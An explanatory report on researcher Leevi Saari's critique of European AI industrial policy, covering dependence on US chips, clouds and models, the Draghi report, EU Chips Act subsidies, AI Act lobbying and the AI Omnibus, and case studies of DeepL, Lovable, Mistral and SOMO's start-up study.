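# Leevi Saari on Big Tech concentration and Europe's AI industrial policy

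## Who is Leevi Saari, and what European policies does he write about?

Leevi Saari researches the political economy of artificial intelligence, meaning who pays for AI, who owns the infrastructure behind it and who profits from it. His central claim is that European public spending on AI is likely to strengthen the US companies that already dominate chips, cloud computing and access to customers, unless governments both tie the money to public-interest goals and act against concentrated power. Nearly all of Europe's AI start-ups, models and computing centres depend on those companies in some way, so funding more such projects can increase the dependence.

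He has made this argument mostly with co-authors, and in fairly cautious terms. Industrial policy here means government use of funding, procurement and rules to steer which industries grow and how. In July 2024, AI Now Institute's *Public Interest AI for Europe* warned that such policy might end up "strengthening, rather than contesting, AI monopolies". In *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) wrote that attempts to secure sovereignty in AI (loosely, Europe's ability to control the technology it depends on) "risk leading to much more entrenched dependence". They deliberately leave open the political question of whether Europe should build AI at all, and how much of it.

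### Career and publications

Saari came to the subject through his work as a policy adviser in the European Parliament. According to his biography at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the AI industry and its power, he worked on four of the EU's main digital laws and had a leading role in key technical negotiations. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms may treat the businesses and users who depend on them. The Digital Services Act gives online platforms duties concerning illegal content and the wider risks of their services. The Data Act covers access to data and includes rules to make switching cloud providers easier. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. He also advised a vice-chair of the Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act are the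 most relevant to his later writing, nearly all of which deals with market power and the difficulty of leaving a cloud provider.

Saari is now a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam and AI Now's EU Policy Fellow. The university lists him in its Faculty of Social and Behavioural Sciences, in a group that works on political economy and transnational governance.

Since 2024 he has published steadily, for policy readers more than for academic ones. The main items are these:

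- July 2024: *Public Interest AI for Europe*, with Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises governments and funders on AI industrial policy. The AI Now Institute dates it to 1 July.
- October 2024: the opening chapter of AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), with Kaltheuner, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The chapter's title is *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy*. The volume is a collection, and other people wrote or gave interviews for many of its chapters. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, and Simona de Heer wrote the one on public procurement, for example, so not everything in "the AI Now report" is Saari's view.
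- October 2024: a Finnish essay under his name alone, *Tekoälyhaaveista tekoälyrealismiin* (2024), roughly "From AI dreams to AI realism". He warned there that an ill-considered rush into AI could increase Europe's dependencies and disrupt social structures that work.
- From 14 November 2024: the newsletter *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, which AI Now publishes. Ten issues came out by June 2025, the first eight of them with Kaltheuner. It was still running in 2026.
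- February 2025: *The EU AI Policy Pivot* (2025), with Daniel Mügge, on the EU's turn away from AI regulation.
- May 2026: *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (2026), with Boxi Wu, a study of companies that offer AI computing in Europe outside the dominant US clouds.
- June 2026: a series with Kaltheuner in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. An introduction appeared on 4 June and two longer pieces on 15 and 29 June, with a further one announced on the choices open to policymakers.

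Saari's smaller pieces include a set of recommendations on EU digital policy from December 2024 and an essay on the AI bubble from May 2026, both listed by FEPS, a Brussels think tank close to Europe's social democrats. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Zuzanna Warso (2026) of the think tank Open Future draws on another of his papers, in which she reports that he describes an "inversion of conditionality". Conditionality means attaching requirements to public money, and in the inversion private financiers set conditions for the state.

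Saari's publishers give some idea of his political position. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which published the study with Wu, has ties to Germany's Social Democrats, and the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, which published the Finnish essay, is its social democratic counterpart in Finland. AI Now is openly critical of the large technology companies. This doesn't count against the arguments, but they come from the centre-left of the European debate and from people who want policy to change.

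### The AI stack, from chip to customer

Most of these texts centre on the idea of an AI stack, the layers an AI product depends on: chips, data centres and cloud, models, applications, and the channels that reach customers. Lovable, a Stockholm company whose chatbot builds a website or an app from a customer's written instructions, illustrates how these layers fit together. It is the main case in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026).

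If a baker in Lyon asks an AI system for a website that takes cake orders, the request is processed on AI chips, which carry out many calculations in parallel. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading supplier. Google also designs its own AI chips.

The chips sit in a data centre, a warehouse-like building that provides power, cooling and network links. Ordinary data centres cannot easily take on this work. Saari and Wu estimate that a traditional rack of servers uses 12 to 15 kilowatts and a rack of AI chips 100 to 150, which is why many AI data centres use liquid cooling where older ones use air. A 10-megawatt data centre used to count as large, but companies now plan sites of 1,000 megawatts, which by some estimates cost around $50 billion each.

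Few companies can pay for that, so most rent. The cloud is the business of renting out computing over the internet, either as bare machines or with varying amounts of software on top. The largest cloud companies, here Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. According to figures that Saari and Wu cite, US hyperscalers have 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European companies have about 15 per cent. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, also gives 70 per cent for the three. These figures cover all cloud computing. Saari and Wu found no systematic data for the AI part alone, an important gap because the dispute is about that part. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and offer a narrower range of services than hyperscalers. Lovable is a Google Cloud customer, and in June 2026 it announced a deal to use much more of Google's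 service.

The model comes next. It is the trained system that turns the baker's request into a working page. Lovable doesn't develop its own model but passes prompts to models made by Anthropic and Google. Lovable makes the product around the model: the screen the baker sees, the steps that turn a model's answer into a live website, and the help when something breaks. Products like this, built on top of existing models, form the application layer.

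Finally, the company has to reach buyers. Lovable can sell through its own website, but it has also linked its product to Google Workspace, the office software that many businesses already use every day. Amazon's comparable channel is AWS Marketplace, an online shop where companies buy software to use in the Amazon cloud they already rent. So in this example, the European company makes the application, while US companies provide the models and the cloud, and one of them also provides a sales channel.

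The same request shows the difference between training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. Anthropic and Google trained their models before the baker typed anything, on large numbers of chips wired closely together in one place, which can be far from any customer. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) explain in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* that inference has to answer single requests quickly and at any hour, so it favours capacity that is spread out, close to users and easy to expand. Inference does not need the latest chips. Saari and Wu use the term "handover blindness" for policy that pays for training on public computers but overlooks that the models then run on US clouds.

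Who may run a model depends on its type. Lovable uses proprietary models, which customers can use only through the developer or its chosen cloud partners. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and the most capable models are of this type. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, so others can run a copy on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral are open-weight. If Lovable built its chatbot on Qwen, it could in principle rent chips from a French or German provider and serve the baker from there. It could not do this with Claude or Gemini, because European cloud companies cannot host those models.

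### European AI policy since 2024

For years the EU's main activity in AI was regulation. Mügge and Saari recall that when its legislators adopted the AI Act in March 2024, the EU boasted of being a regulatory superpower. The EU had also planned to invest. In December 2018 the European Commission, its executive, set a target of at least €1 billion a year for AI. Investment has since become central to the EU's approach. According to Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026), the EU has come to treat AI as a strategic industrial sector. Saari and Wu attribute this change partly to geopolitics, saying that the second Trump administration made officials less interested in restraining foreign companies by law and more interested in having capacity at home.

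In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, published a report on European competitiveness that became the reference point for most of what followed. To reverse the EU's relative economic decline, he proposed raising public and private investment by €800 billion a year, making reforms in trade and other fields, and reducing dependence on foreign technology. AI Now published its report the following month, and Saari used the subtitle of his Finnish essay to ask what Europe would do after Draghi.

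At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a target of €200 billion for AI investment. According to Warso, €50 billion of this is from the Commission's side, under the name InvestAI, and private investors pledged the other €150 billion over five years.

The Commission's broader programme, the AI Continent Action Plan, followed on 9 April 2025. It aims to make Europe a place where companies develop AI as well as use it. One of its goals, according to Saari and Wu, is to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2033. Saari's newsletter had an issue on the plan within a week. A companion programme, the Apply AI Strategy, aims to get European companies and public bodies to use more AI, and by April 2026 the Commission had earmarked €1 billion in funding calls for it.

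This effort includes two kinds of computing centre. AI factories are extensions of EuroHPC, the network of publicly funded supercomputers that includes LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. AI gigafactories are much larger centres, planned with EU public support and private money, and the Commission wants them so that developers can train the most advanced models in Europe. According to Warso, roughly €20 billion is now being assembled for them. Colossus, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, has 100,000 AI chips and draws 150 megawatts, which Saari and Wu place in the range forecast for a gigafactory. They also note that policymakers were still discussing how far both kinds of centre could be used for inference as well as training.

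On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers semiconductors, AI, cloud and open-source software. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British security think tank RUSI, treats the package as an answer to Draghi's call for less foreign dependence. The package includes two proposed laws: the Chips Act 2.0, which is meant to increase Europe's supply of chips, and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank that works on EU policy, sees CADA's rules on cloud computing as the centrepiece of the package.

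CADA has two main aims. The first is to triple the continent's cloud capacity, because the Commission thinks Europe has too few data centres and relies on a handful of foreign hyperscalers. The second is to direct part of public-sector demand to European providers and to grade cloud and AI systems on four levels by how sovereign and secure they are. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the grading is meant to ensure that no supplier, and no foreign government acting through one, has a "kill switch" over services used for sensitive public work. Kaltheuner and Saari published the introduction to their series the day after the Commission presented the package, when CADA was still a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states could amend.

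## What does Saari object to in the case for AI competitiveness and lighter rules?

Mario Draghi's report of September 2024 gives the fullest version of the case that Saari argues against. Draghi's main worry was productivity, roughly what an economy produces per hour of work. It has grown slowly in the EU for years, and he attributed much of the productivity gap with the United States to Europe's failure to profit from the internet boom. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) summarised his message as a choice between changing course and a "slow agony", with AI as a chance to recover lost ground. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, supports part of his diagnosis, noting that Europe's information technology sector has added much less to growth than America's.

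On AI, Draghi pointed out that Europe has no hyperscaler of its own and that around 70 per cent of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the US. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products.) CFG's *Silicon dreams, European realities* opens with his warning that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad".

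Besides the extra €800 billion a year in investment, Draghi wanted fewer regulatory barriers, more uniform rules across the single market, and a competition policy that lets European companies merge and grow. For AI, he proposed that developers of generative AI cooperate with large companies in fields such as carmaking and telecoms, with protection from EU antitrust enforcement. He also wanted low trade barriers with the US so that Europeans could keep buying the newest models and chips. Burcu Kilic attacks the trade proposals in her chapter of the 2024 AI Now Institute report, but credits Draghi with asking who gains from growth and with wanting trade unions and civil society to help set the goals. Tremolada (2025) reported in Il Sole 24 Ore that Draghi was still making the case for AI in December 2025, when he told an audience in Milan that Europe risks stagnation if it doesn't bet on the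 technology.

Draghi and Saari are both worried about dependence, then. They disagree about whether more money and looser rules would reduce it.

### Undefined goals and assumed gains

Saari first responded at length in the opening chapter of *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, written with Kaltheuner, Kak and Myers West. They begin by questioning the word "competitiveness", citing the economist Paul Krugman, who in the 1990s called it meaningless when applied to national economies. Krugman was answering Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, who had blamed Europe's troubles on too little investment in high technology. Europeans had said much the same about Japan in the 1970s and 1980s. Two companies selling the same product compete for the same customers, but countries don't compete in that way, since a richer United States is also a bigger market for European exports.

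"Sovereignty" is no clearer, according to the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute report. Officials use the word to mean state power, control over data or strategic autonomy, and these can conflict. A Microsoft-owned data centre in Frankfurt may keep German data in Germany, but a US company still decides what it costs and whether it stays on. Even "AI" covers both a small model running on one factory computer and a system that needs thousands of chips, so a policy of adopting "AI" everywhere does not specify what a government should buy.

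The complaint about sovereignty is stronger than the one about competitiveness. Draghi's central measure is productivity, which economists can define and calculate, and Krugman's objection doesn't apply to it. But sovereignty can mean keeping data at home or being able to leave a supplier, and governments with these different aims need different contracts and quite possibly different suppliers.

Saari and his three co-authors also question policymakers' growing assumption that investment in AI will raise productivity across the EU. They cite economists who expect gains that are significant but smaller than the industry promises. They add that past automation sometimes raised costs and inequality without making people better off. They find it unclear whether "improvement" in public services means better services or cheaper ones. They doubt that gains would spread evenly, because most leading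 European AI start-ups are French or German.

For the size of the gains, they rely mainly on a May 2024 article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which is now dated. Acemoglu wrote it about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Models have since become far more capable, and companies have had two more years to work out how to use them, so a modest forecast from 2024 is poor evidence for a modest forecast now. The later arguments on Draghi's side don't rest on measurements of AI's effect either. ECIPE links greater use of digital technology to productivity across EU countries, sectors and firms, but it looks at digital technology in general, and productive firms may simply buy more of it. In Milan, Draghi argued from two centuries of technological progress, which is a good reason to expect gains but weak evidence of their size or of who in Europe would get them.

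Saari's objection can hold even if the productivity gains from AI are large. Suppose a French bank cuts its costs by a fifth by using a US model on a US cloud. The bank is more productive, even after paying its suppliers, but it also depends on them more. Faster adoption can therefore serve Draghi's aim of raising productivity at the expense of his aim of reducing dependence, and this conflict grows as the models improve. The objection is close to the warning in Saari's Finnish essay, and it holds up much better under high productivity growth than the doubts about Acemoglu's numbers do.

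### Public money and the Chips Act

The third step in the opening chapter is about where the money ends up. Cecilia Rikap, an economist who also wrote a chapter of the report, describes the AI market as a settled core of Big Tech companies with a turbulent periphery of start-ups around it. The core controls data, computing and access to customers, so it can steer what the start-ups invent and take much of the profit. On this view, a subsidy to a start-up reaches the core when the start-up pays its cloud bill, and a lively European start-up scene could even strengthen Big Tech while appearing to challenge it.

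Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk supply the report's most detailed example, the EU Chips Act. The EU wanted the Act to mobilise €43 billion and raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030. Intel, a US company, was set to be by far the largest beneficiary. In 2023 it announced a €30 billion investment in Germany, after pressing the government to raise its subsidy to €10 billion. Poland offered €1.7 billion for another project. The Commission approved the Polish project on 13 September 2024, and within days Intel paused its investments in Europe.

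Silva and Merk object to the terms of the subsidies as much as to the result. The Act set no social, environmental or redistributive conditions on them. Lobbying records show that senior Commission officials met Intel twenty times about the plans, about 15 per cent of all their meetings on the subject, and did not meet trade unions or civil society groups. When the research organisation SOMO asked the German government what conditions it had attached to the €10 billion, the government refused to answer. It said that if it disclosed them, it could lose Intel's trust and so harm relations with the United States.

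This is damning evidence about access and secrecy, but weaker evidence that public money entrenches the companies that dominate AI. Intel led the market for ordinary processors, but by Silva and Merk's own account it had fallen far behind in AI chips and wanted the subsidies to fill a gap in its finances, so Germany was backing an incumbent in decline. A clause on wages or emissions would not have kept Intel in Europe. A financial condition, such as a duty to repay any money already received if the company abandoned the project, would have been more useful.

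### Conditions, procurement and public infrastructure

The alternative that Saari and his co-authors propose centres on attaching labour, climate and accountability conditions to any public money a company receives. They would extend these conditions to public land, water and energy, which would give governments leverage over data centres they don't subsidise. They want trade unions, civil society and affected communities to help write the conditions, and the public to be able to see whether companies meet them. Conditions could also require openness from publicly funded AI projects, although Udbhav Tiwari argues in his chapter that open-source AI won't weaken large companies' dominance without antitrust enforcement. Silva and Merk want strict limits on share buybacks. They cite SOMO's calculation that the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML received €4.4 billion in tax rebates between 2014 and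 2023 and passed 80 per cent of its profits on to shareholders.

Kim van Sparrentak and Simona de Heer focus on the money governments already spend on procurement. The Dutch government alone pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of euros, and they ask what would happen if the Commission and all the member states spent such sums on European infrastructure. They overstate the problem when they describe public buyers as bound by the lowest price. EU law already lets buyers weigh quality, and Amsterdam, their own example, considers privacy and sustainability when it buys IT. They would make such criteria compulsory.

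Other contributors want public infrastructure. Francesca Bria sets out the EuroStack, a plan for publicly funded alternatives to the services Europe now imports. Francesco Bonfiglio draws on the failure of Gaia-X, an earlier attempt at a European cloud, and proposes connecting many providers and building physical capacity instead of promoting national champions. Zuzanna Warso warns that such projects can easily become digitisation for its own sake, without public ownership or a public function. According to the opening chapter, a government also can't easily repurpose infrastructure for training very large models if the bet on such models fails.

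All this could slow investment or drive it away. The report's best comparison is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US counterpart of the EU law. Applicants had to present a workforce plan that covered training, competitive wages and affordable childcare, and the government could stop the funding or demand it back. Intel still applied and became the largest recipient, so demanding conditions don't necessarily deter companies. Enforcement was less impressive. The government gave preference to companies that promised no buybacks for five years, yet BAE Systems won its subsidy during a $2 billion buyback.

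European governments would be bargaining from a weaker position. Germany had to raise its bid to get Intel at all, and most of the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced is to come from private investors, who can invest elsewhere. Consultation also takes time. In June 2026 a group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff published *Europe 2031*, a long scenario about the consequences of inaction. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the group thinks Europe must accept "ugly trade-offs" if it doesn't want to fall behind. The group also advises against relying entirely on moonshot projects, which is close to Saari's own view.

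Van Sparrentak and de Heer ask for binding criteria on sustainability, social standards and privacy, and also for procedures simple enough for small businesses and non-profits. It will be hard to have both, and the 2024 report hardly deals with this problem. A start-up with twelve employees probably can't meet thirty conditions that a company with a large legal department can. A long list of conditions could therefore send public money to the incumbents it was supposed to restrain. A few conditions aimed directly at dependence, such as repayment if a project collapses and a right to move to another provider, would suit Saari's purpose better.

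### Enforcement and market power

The opening chapter ends by rejecting the choice between regulation and innovation, on the grounds that every market has rules and governments only choose which ones. It argues that weak enforcement of Europe's existing data protection and competition laws helped create today's concentration, and so contributed to Europe's weakness in AI. Companies that relied on personal data could grow with little restraint, which kept other business models from emerging. This explanation is plausible for advertising and social media, where the largest companies earned much of the money they now spend on AI. It explains less about Nvidia or Amazon's cloud business, which didn't grow through surveillance.

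Saari developed the argument under his own name in a December 2024 chapter on competition policy for *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem*, a study by Bria, Ryan and colleagues (2024). He thinks Brussels judges competition too narrowly, by prices and efficiency. The older, political reason for fighting monopolies was that a dominant company can turn its market position into influence over government. In AI, such a company can also decide how the technology develops.

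He traces this power through the AI stack and counts data, skilled people and computing among its sources. In the chip supply chain, he puts Nvidia's share of design at 88 per cent and TSMC's share of manufacturing at 90 per cent. He expects little from ordinary antitrust cases because the same few companies are strong in several layers. Such cases may make Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete harder with one another, but they won't change the structure that keeps others out. He also says that authorities don't use their tools while a company's power is still new, and that the tools no longer work once that power is entrenched.

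Saari wants the authorities to act earlier and to look at the structure of the whole market. The Commission's departments should coordinate their enforcement, and merger rules should cover deals that are effectively takeovers. On spending, he would support alternative infrastructure providers and more efficient kinds of model, and he warns against adopting AI in public services for its own sake. He doesn't treat competition as a goal in itself, because more companies racing to build the same harmful product would be no improvement, and people would still have to decide democratically what AI is for.

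This position is more careful than a general call to break up Big Tech, but it largely doesn't answer Draghi's argument about size. Draghi wanted European companies to merge because small ones can't pay for infrastructure on this scale. Saari's alternative providers would have the same costs. They will struggle to compete with hyperscalers if they stay small, and if they grow large enough to compete, Europe will have dominant companies of its own to restrain.

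### Lobbying over the AI Act

The argument about lighter rules became most concrete in the fight over the AI Act, which in 2023 was about foundation models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers, and that November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, made the technical argument against regulating the models in a statement that Willison reproduces on his website. Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine or a programming language. Nobody regulates C, he said, even though criminals can write malware in it, so the law should regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself.

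The comparison is weak in one respect because, unlike a programming language, which does nothing until someone writes a program, a foundation model comes with abilities and faults that its customers often can't inspect or remove. Rules on use alone would put the burden on the small companies that build applications. In the final Act, legislators kept duties for developers of general-purpose models. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024.

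In the opening chapter, Saari and his co-authors call the idea that regulation merely burdens European companies a long-standing argument of US technology companies and their allies. That description doesn't fit the events of 2023 well, because Mistral had its own reasons to want fewer duties and the EU's three largest governments took its side. The chapter's own market research offers a better explanation. European AI companies sell compliance with EU law as an advantage over US rivals, and Saari and his co-authors expected this to create pressure for interpretations of the law that suit European companies. Such companies can sensibly favour regulation in general while opposing the parts that apply to them.

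By mid-2025, what industry wanted was being called "simplification". Saari put the word in quotation marks in the title of his 19 June newsletter, *“Simplification” of the AI Act and Mistral Compute*, and called the process a "playbook for hollowing out the AI Act". Business leaders soon asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they wanted time to prepare and to allow "further simplification" of the rules. The Commission refused at first. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that its spokesman said on 4 July 2025 that there would be no pause or grace period. A few days later, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the law, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

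The pressure continued, much of it from the United States. Big Tech spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to two campaign groups cited in Verdict (2025), though that figure covers all subjects, not just the AI Act. President Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus.

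The industry's best argument was that companies need technical standards to know how to comply with the Act's strictest duties, and the standards were late. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked what the point of the rules was if companies couldn't comply with them, as Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports. The European AI Forum (2025), which speaks for European AI companies, added that overlapping EU laws are a heavy burden on start-ups. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed to address the delay in standards by applying the high-risk rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, and by a fixed date at the latest.

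EU institutions agreed on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026 and have since approved it. AlgorithmWatch, which opposed the Omnibus, reports in *The AI Omnibus* that the final deal delays the duties for high-risk systems, weakens public transparency and changes how the Act applies to industrial AI. ECNL, another opponent, concedes in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous changes. Part of the industry wanted the Omnibus to go further, and during the negotiations Valembois (2026), of the Business Software Alliance, warned that it could become a missed opportunity "dressed up as reform".

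"Hollowing out" is too strong, since the Act still has its duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. "Playbook" is more accurate, because late standards were a good reason to postpone the duties that depended on them but not to weaken transparency, and the business leaders had said in 2025 that they also wanted the pause for further simplification. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, takes a position between the two sides, arguing that simplification should mean clearer duties and consistent procedures, without deregulation.

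The AI Act matters less to Saari's main concern, though, than all this lobbying suggests. It is a safety law, and delaying it relieves Microsoft as well as a start-up in Berlin. He and his co-authors never thought the Act sufficient, and in 2024 they criticised its exemptions for police and migration authorities. The Commission's wider digital package of November 2025 also reopened the Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud providers have far more to do with who holds power in the AI market.

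## Why do European AI companies end up relying on Big Tech?

In their June 2026 series, Kaltheuner and Saari attribute European AI companies' reliance on Big Tech mostly to what a company needs as it grows. A start-up with customers in one region can run its product on its own servers or rent from a small cloud provider. Once it has customers around the world who expect near-instant answers, it needs computers close to all of them. It also needs a way to sell to large companies, which often find it easiest to buy through a supplier they already use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer both, and few other companies do.

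Europe becomes more dependent on Big Tech without anyone having to intend it, through what Kaltheuner and Saari call "countless rational and perfectly reasonable individual choices". Policymakers have tended to assume that more European AI companies must be good for Europe, and the series sets out to test that assumption on particular companies.

### DeepL's move to Amazon's cloud

The most telling of these is DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, because it started out much more independent than most. It launched in 2017, develops its own models in a Swedish data centre and used to process customers' texts only on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, which is partly why customers who cared about privacy chose it. In April 2026 it told customers it would also use Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Daniel Herbig's *DeepL*, an article on the German technology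 site heise, the change took effect on 20 May. Customers who objected could keep their subscriptions only until the end of the billing period, and no later than 31 December.

Some customers were angry. Sifted's *'Europe is a digital colony'* (2026) quotes one who had picked DeepL because it was "a German company, on German infrastructure, under German law". Kaltheuner and Saari think such critics mistake "a structural pull" for "a moral choice". Managers more committed to Europe would have faced the same pressures. Multinational customers want the same service everywhere. DeepL is moving into live voice translation, where a speaker in Singapore can't wait for data to travel to southern Sweden and back. Building its own data centres would have meant borrowing heavily just before a planned stock-market listing. Selling through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop, helps a small company compete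 with Google Translate.

Most of this is inferred from the market, but DeepL gives similar reasons. It says it needs low latency (a short delay between request and answer) and real-time performance worldwide.

This explanation fits Singapore better than Munich. DeepL says on its support pages that it relies on AWS alone outside Europe but combines AWS with its own servers within Europe. Distance can't be the reason for using AWS in Europe, where DeepL already had data centres. It could presumably have kept European customers on its own machines, or rented extra ones from a European provider, though it would then have had to run two systems. Selling through AWS Marketplace doesn't explain the move either, since DeepL announced its listing there on 19 February 2026, two months before it wrote to customers about the hosting. So the move was partly an ordinary decision about cost and convenience,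 and DeepL had more choice than Kaltheuner and Saari suggest.

DeepL has also kept a good deal of control. It still owns its models, encrypts the data and lets customers hold their own encryption keys. This protects confidentiality, but would not help if Amazon raised its prices or stopped the service.

Kaltheuner and Saari say that no European provider could have offered what DeepL needed, yet they reject the conclusion that AWS simply has a better product. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the *Europe 2031* scenario, draws that conclusion in Jahangir's *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026), a podcast debate with Kaltheuner. He says European companies choose American clouds because the service is better, and that the remedy is ordinary economic policy, meaning more capital, more skilled people and easier conditions for growth. Kaltheuner replies that competition authorities have found strong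 evidence of cloud companies abusing their position. Both can be right, since AWS offers DeepL a better service partly because it has so many customers, some of whom would find it hard to leave.

### Lovable and Mistral

Lovable, the website-building company, is more exposed than DeepL because it rents its models as well. In April 2026, images on X appeared to show that Anthropic, one of its two model suppliers, had added an app builder to its own chatbot. Weeks later Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with start-ups that had built legal products on Claude. Software developers call this being "sherlocked", after Apple added a feature that made another company's popular tool redundant.

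Relying on suppliers is an old risk, but Kaltheuner and Saari argue that it is worse in AI. Salesforce and Adobe bought ordinary inputs from suppliers that had no plans to enter their markets, whereas Lovable's suppliers plan to enter its market and also set the cost of every request a customer makes. Google is both a supplier and an investor. Its fund CapitalG led Lovable's latest funding round, and Google also owns part of Anthropic.

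Images on social media are weak evidence, though, and Kaltheuner and Saari give no figures for customers or revenue that Lovable has lost. The company was valued at $6.6 billion when they wrote. They do show convincingly that Anthropic and Google have the means and a motive to compete with it.

Lovable could try to avoid depending on one developer by switching models. Many start-ups design their products to allow this, and companies such as Germany's Langdock sell software that makes it easier. Kaltheuner and Saari see two problems. A product tuned to one model may perform better than one that has to work with any of them. Prices are also low across the sector while developers fight for market share, so they could all rise together. Kaltheuner and Saari take open-weight models more seriously, but point out that only a few labs release the largest ones and that running them still takes scarce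 chips.

The reply is stronger than they allow. A developer can stop publishing new models, but it can't recall copies others have already downloaded. Frederike Kaltheuner's critique of the scenario, *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the leading models are now only three to four months ahead of the next tier, down from one to two years in 2023–24. A model a few months behind is probably good enough for someone who wants a website for a bakery. Being able to switch models gives Lovable some bargaining power over Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce Google's hold on the cloud and the sales channel.

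Mistral, the French model developer, shows what a start-up can gain from Big Tech. Under a deal made in February 2024, when Mistral was less than a year old, Microsoft invested €15 million and offered Mistral's models to its cloud customers. In return, according to SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*, Mistral had to commit to using Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also left open the possibility of working together on models for particular industries and on services for European public bodies. This was a sensible trade for a young company, and it didn't tie Mistral to Microsoft permanently. Mistral is now building its own data centres, although with Nvidia's support.

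In September 2025 the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its biggest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. US venture capital firms had led Mistral's earlier large funding rounds. The difference matters for Kaltheuner and Saari's argument about ownership because venture funds have to return money to their own investors within a set period, so an early sale to a rich US company suits them well. Most of Lovable's 54 investors are venture funds. ASML does not face the same pressure to sell early. But Mistral's American investors kept their stakes, and much of what the company spends on computing still goes to Nvidia.

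### SOMO's study of twelve start-ups

Evidence from outside Saari's work comes from SOMO, which in 2025 traced the suppliers and sales channels of the 12 most valuable start-ups developing generative AI models. Eleven of them used Nvidia's chips. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the computing power to train and run their models, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms.

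The sample covers the whole world, so it can't establish how common this is among European start-ups. SOMO also selected the most valuable companies, which are those that train large models and need the most computing. The counts don't measure how deep the dependence goes either. A company that lists its model on Amazon's platform as one of several sales channels counts the same as one that couldn't survive without the platform.

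In the study, success and a lot of money didn't free these companies from the large suppliers. Three companies did not sell through the big platforms. Inflection and Adept had lost most of their staff to Microsoft and Amazon respectively, in deals that also transferred their technology. The third, Germany's Aleph Alpha, built a modest data centre and rented the rest of its computing capacity from smaller providers. It later gave up on large models. Its chief executive explained that the tech giants don't need to earn a return on models, because they use them to strengthen their existing businesses. Elon Musk's xAI built its own enormous data centre, but few founders have enough money to do the same.

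SOMO also describes how the cloud can restrict a customer's choice of model. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude for its historical archives. According to research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Parliament could choose only from models available on AWS, because the EU institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon. A European developer that wanted the contract would first have had to offer its model on AWS.

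### Partnerships and merger control

Competition authorities normally review mergers before they happen. Under EU law, a deal counts as a merger if one company gains lasting control over another, meaning decisive influence over its strategy, and the companies' sales usually have to pass certain thresholds for the deal to be reviewed. A cloud company can get much of what it wants without control by taking a small stake in a start-up and agreeing that the start-up will use its cloud. A start-up worth billions may also have sales too small to meet the thresholds.

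Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate deals that give one company "material influence" over another, which is a lower test than control. In May 2024 it decided that Microsoft had not gained such influence over Mistral, so it had no power to investigate that deal further. In March 2025 it closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, concluding that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but had not gone on to control it. The European Commission had also decided in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

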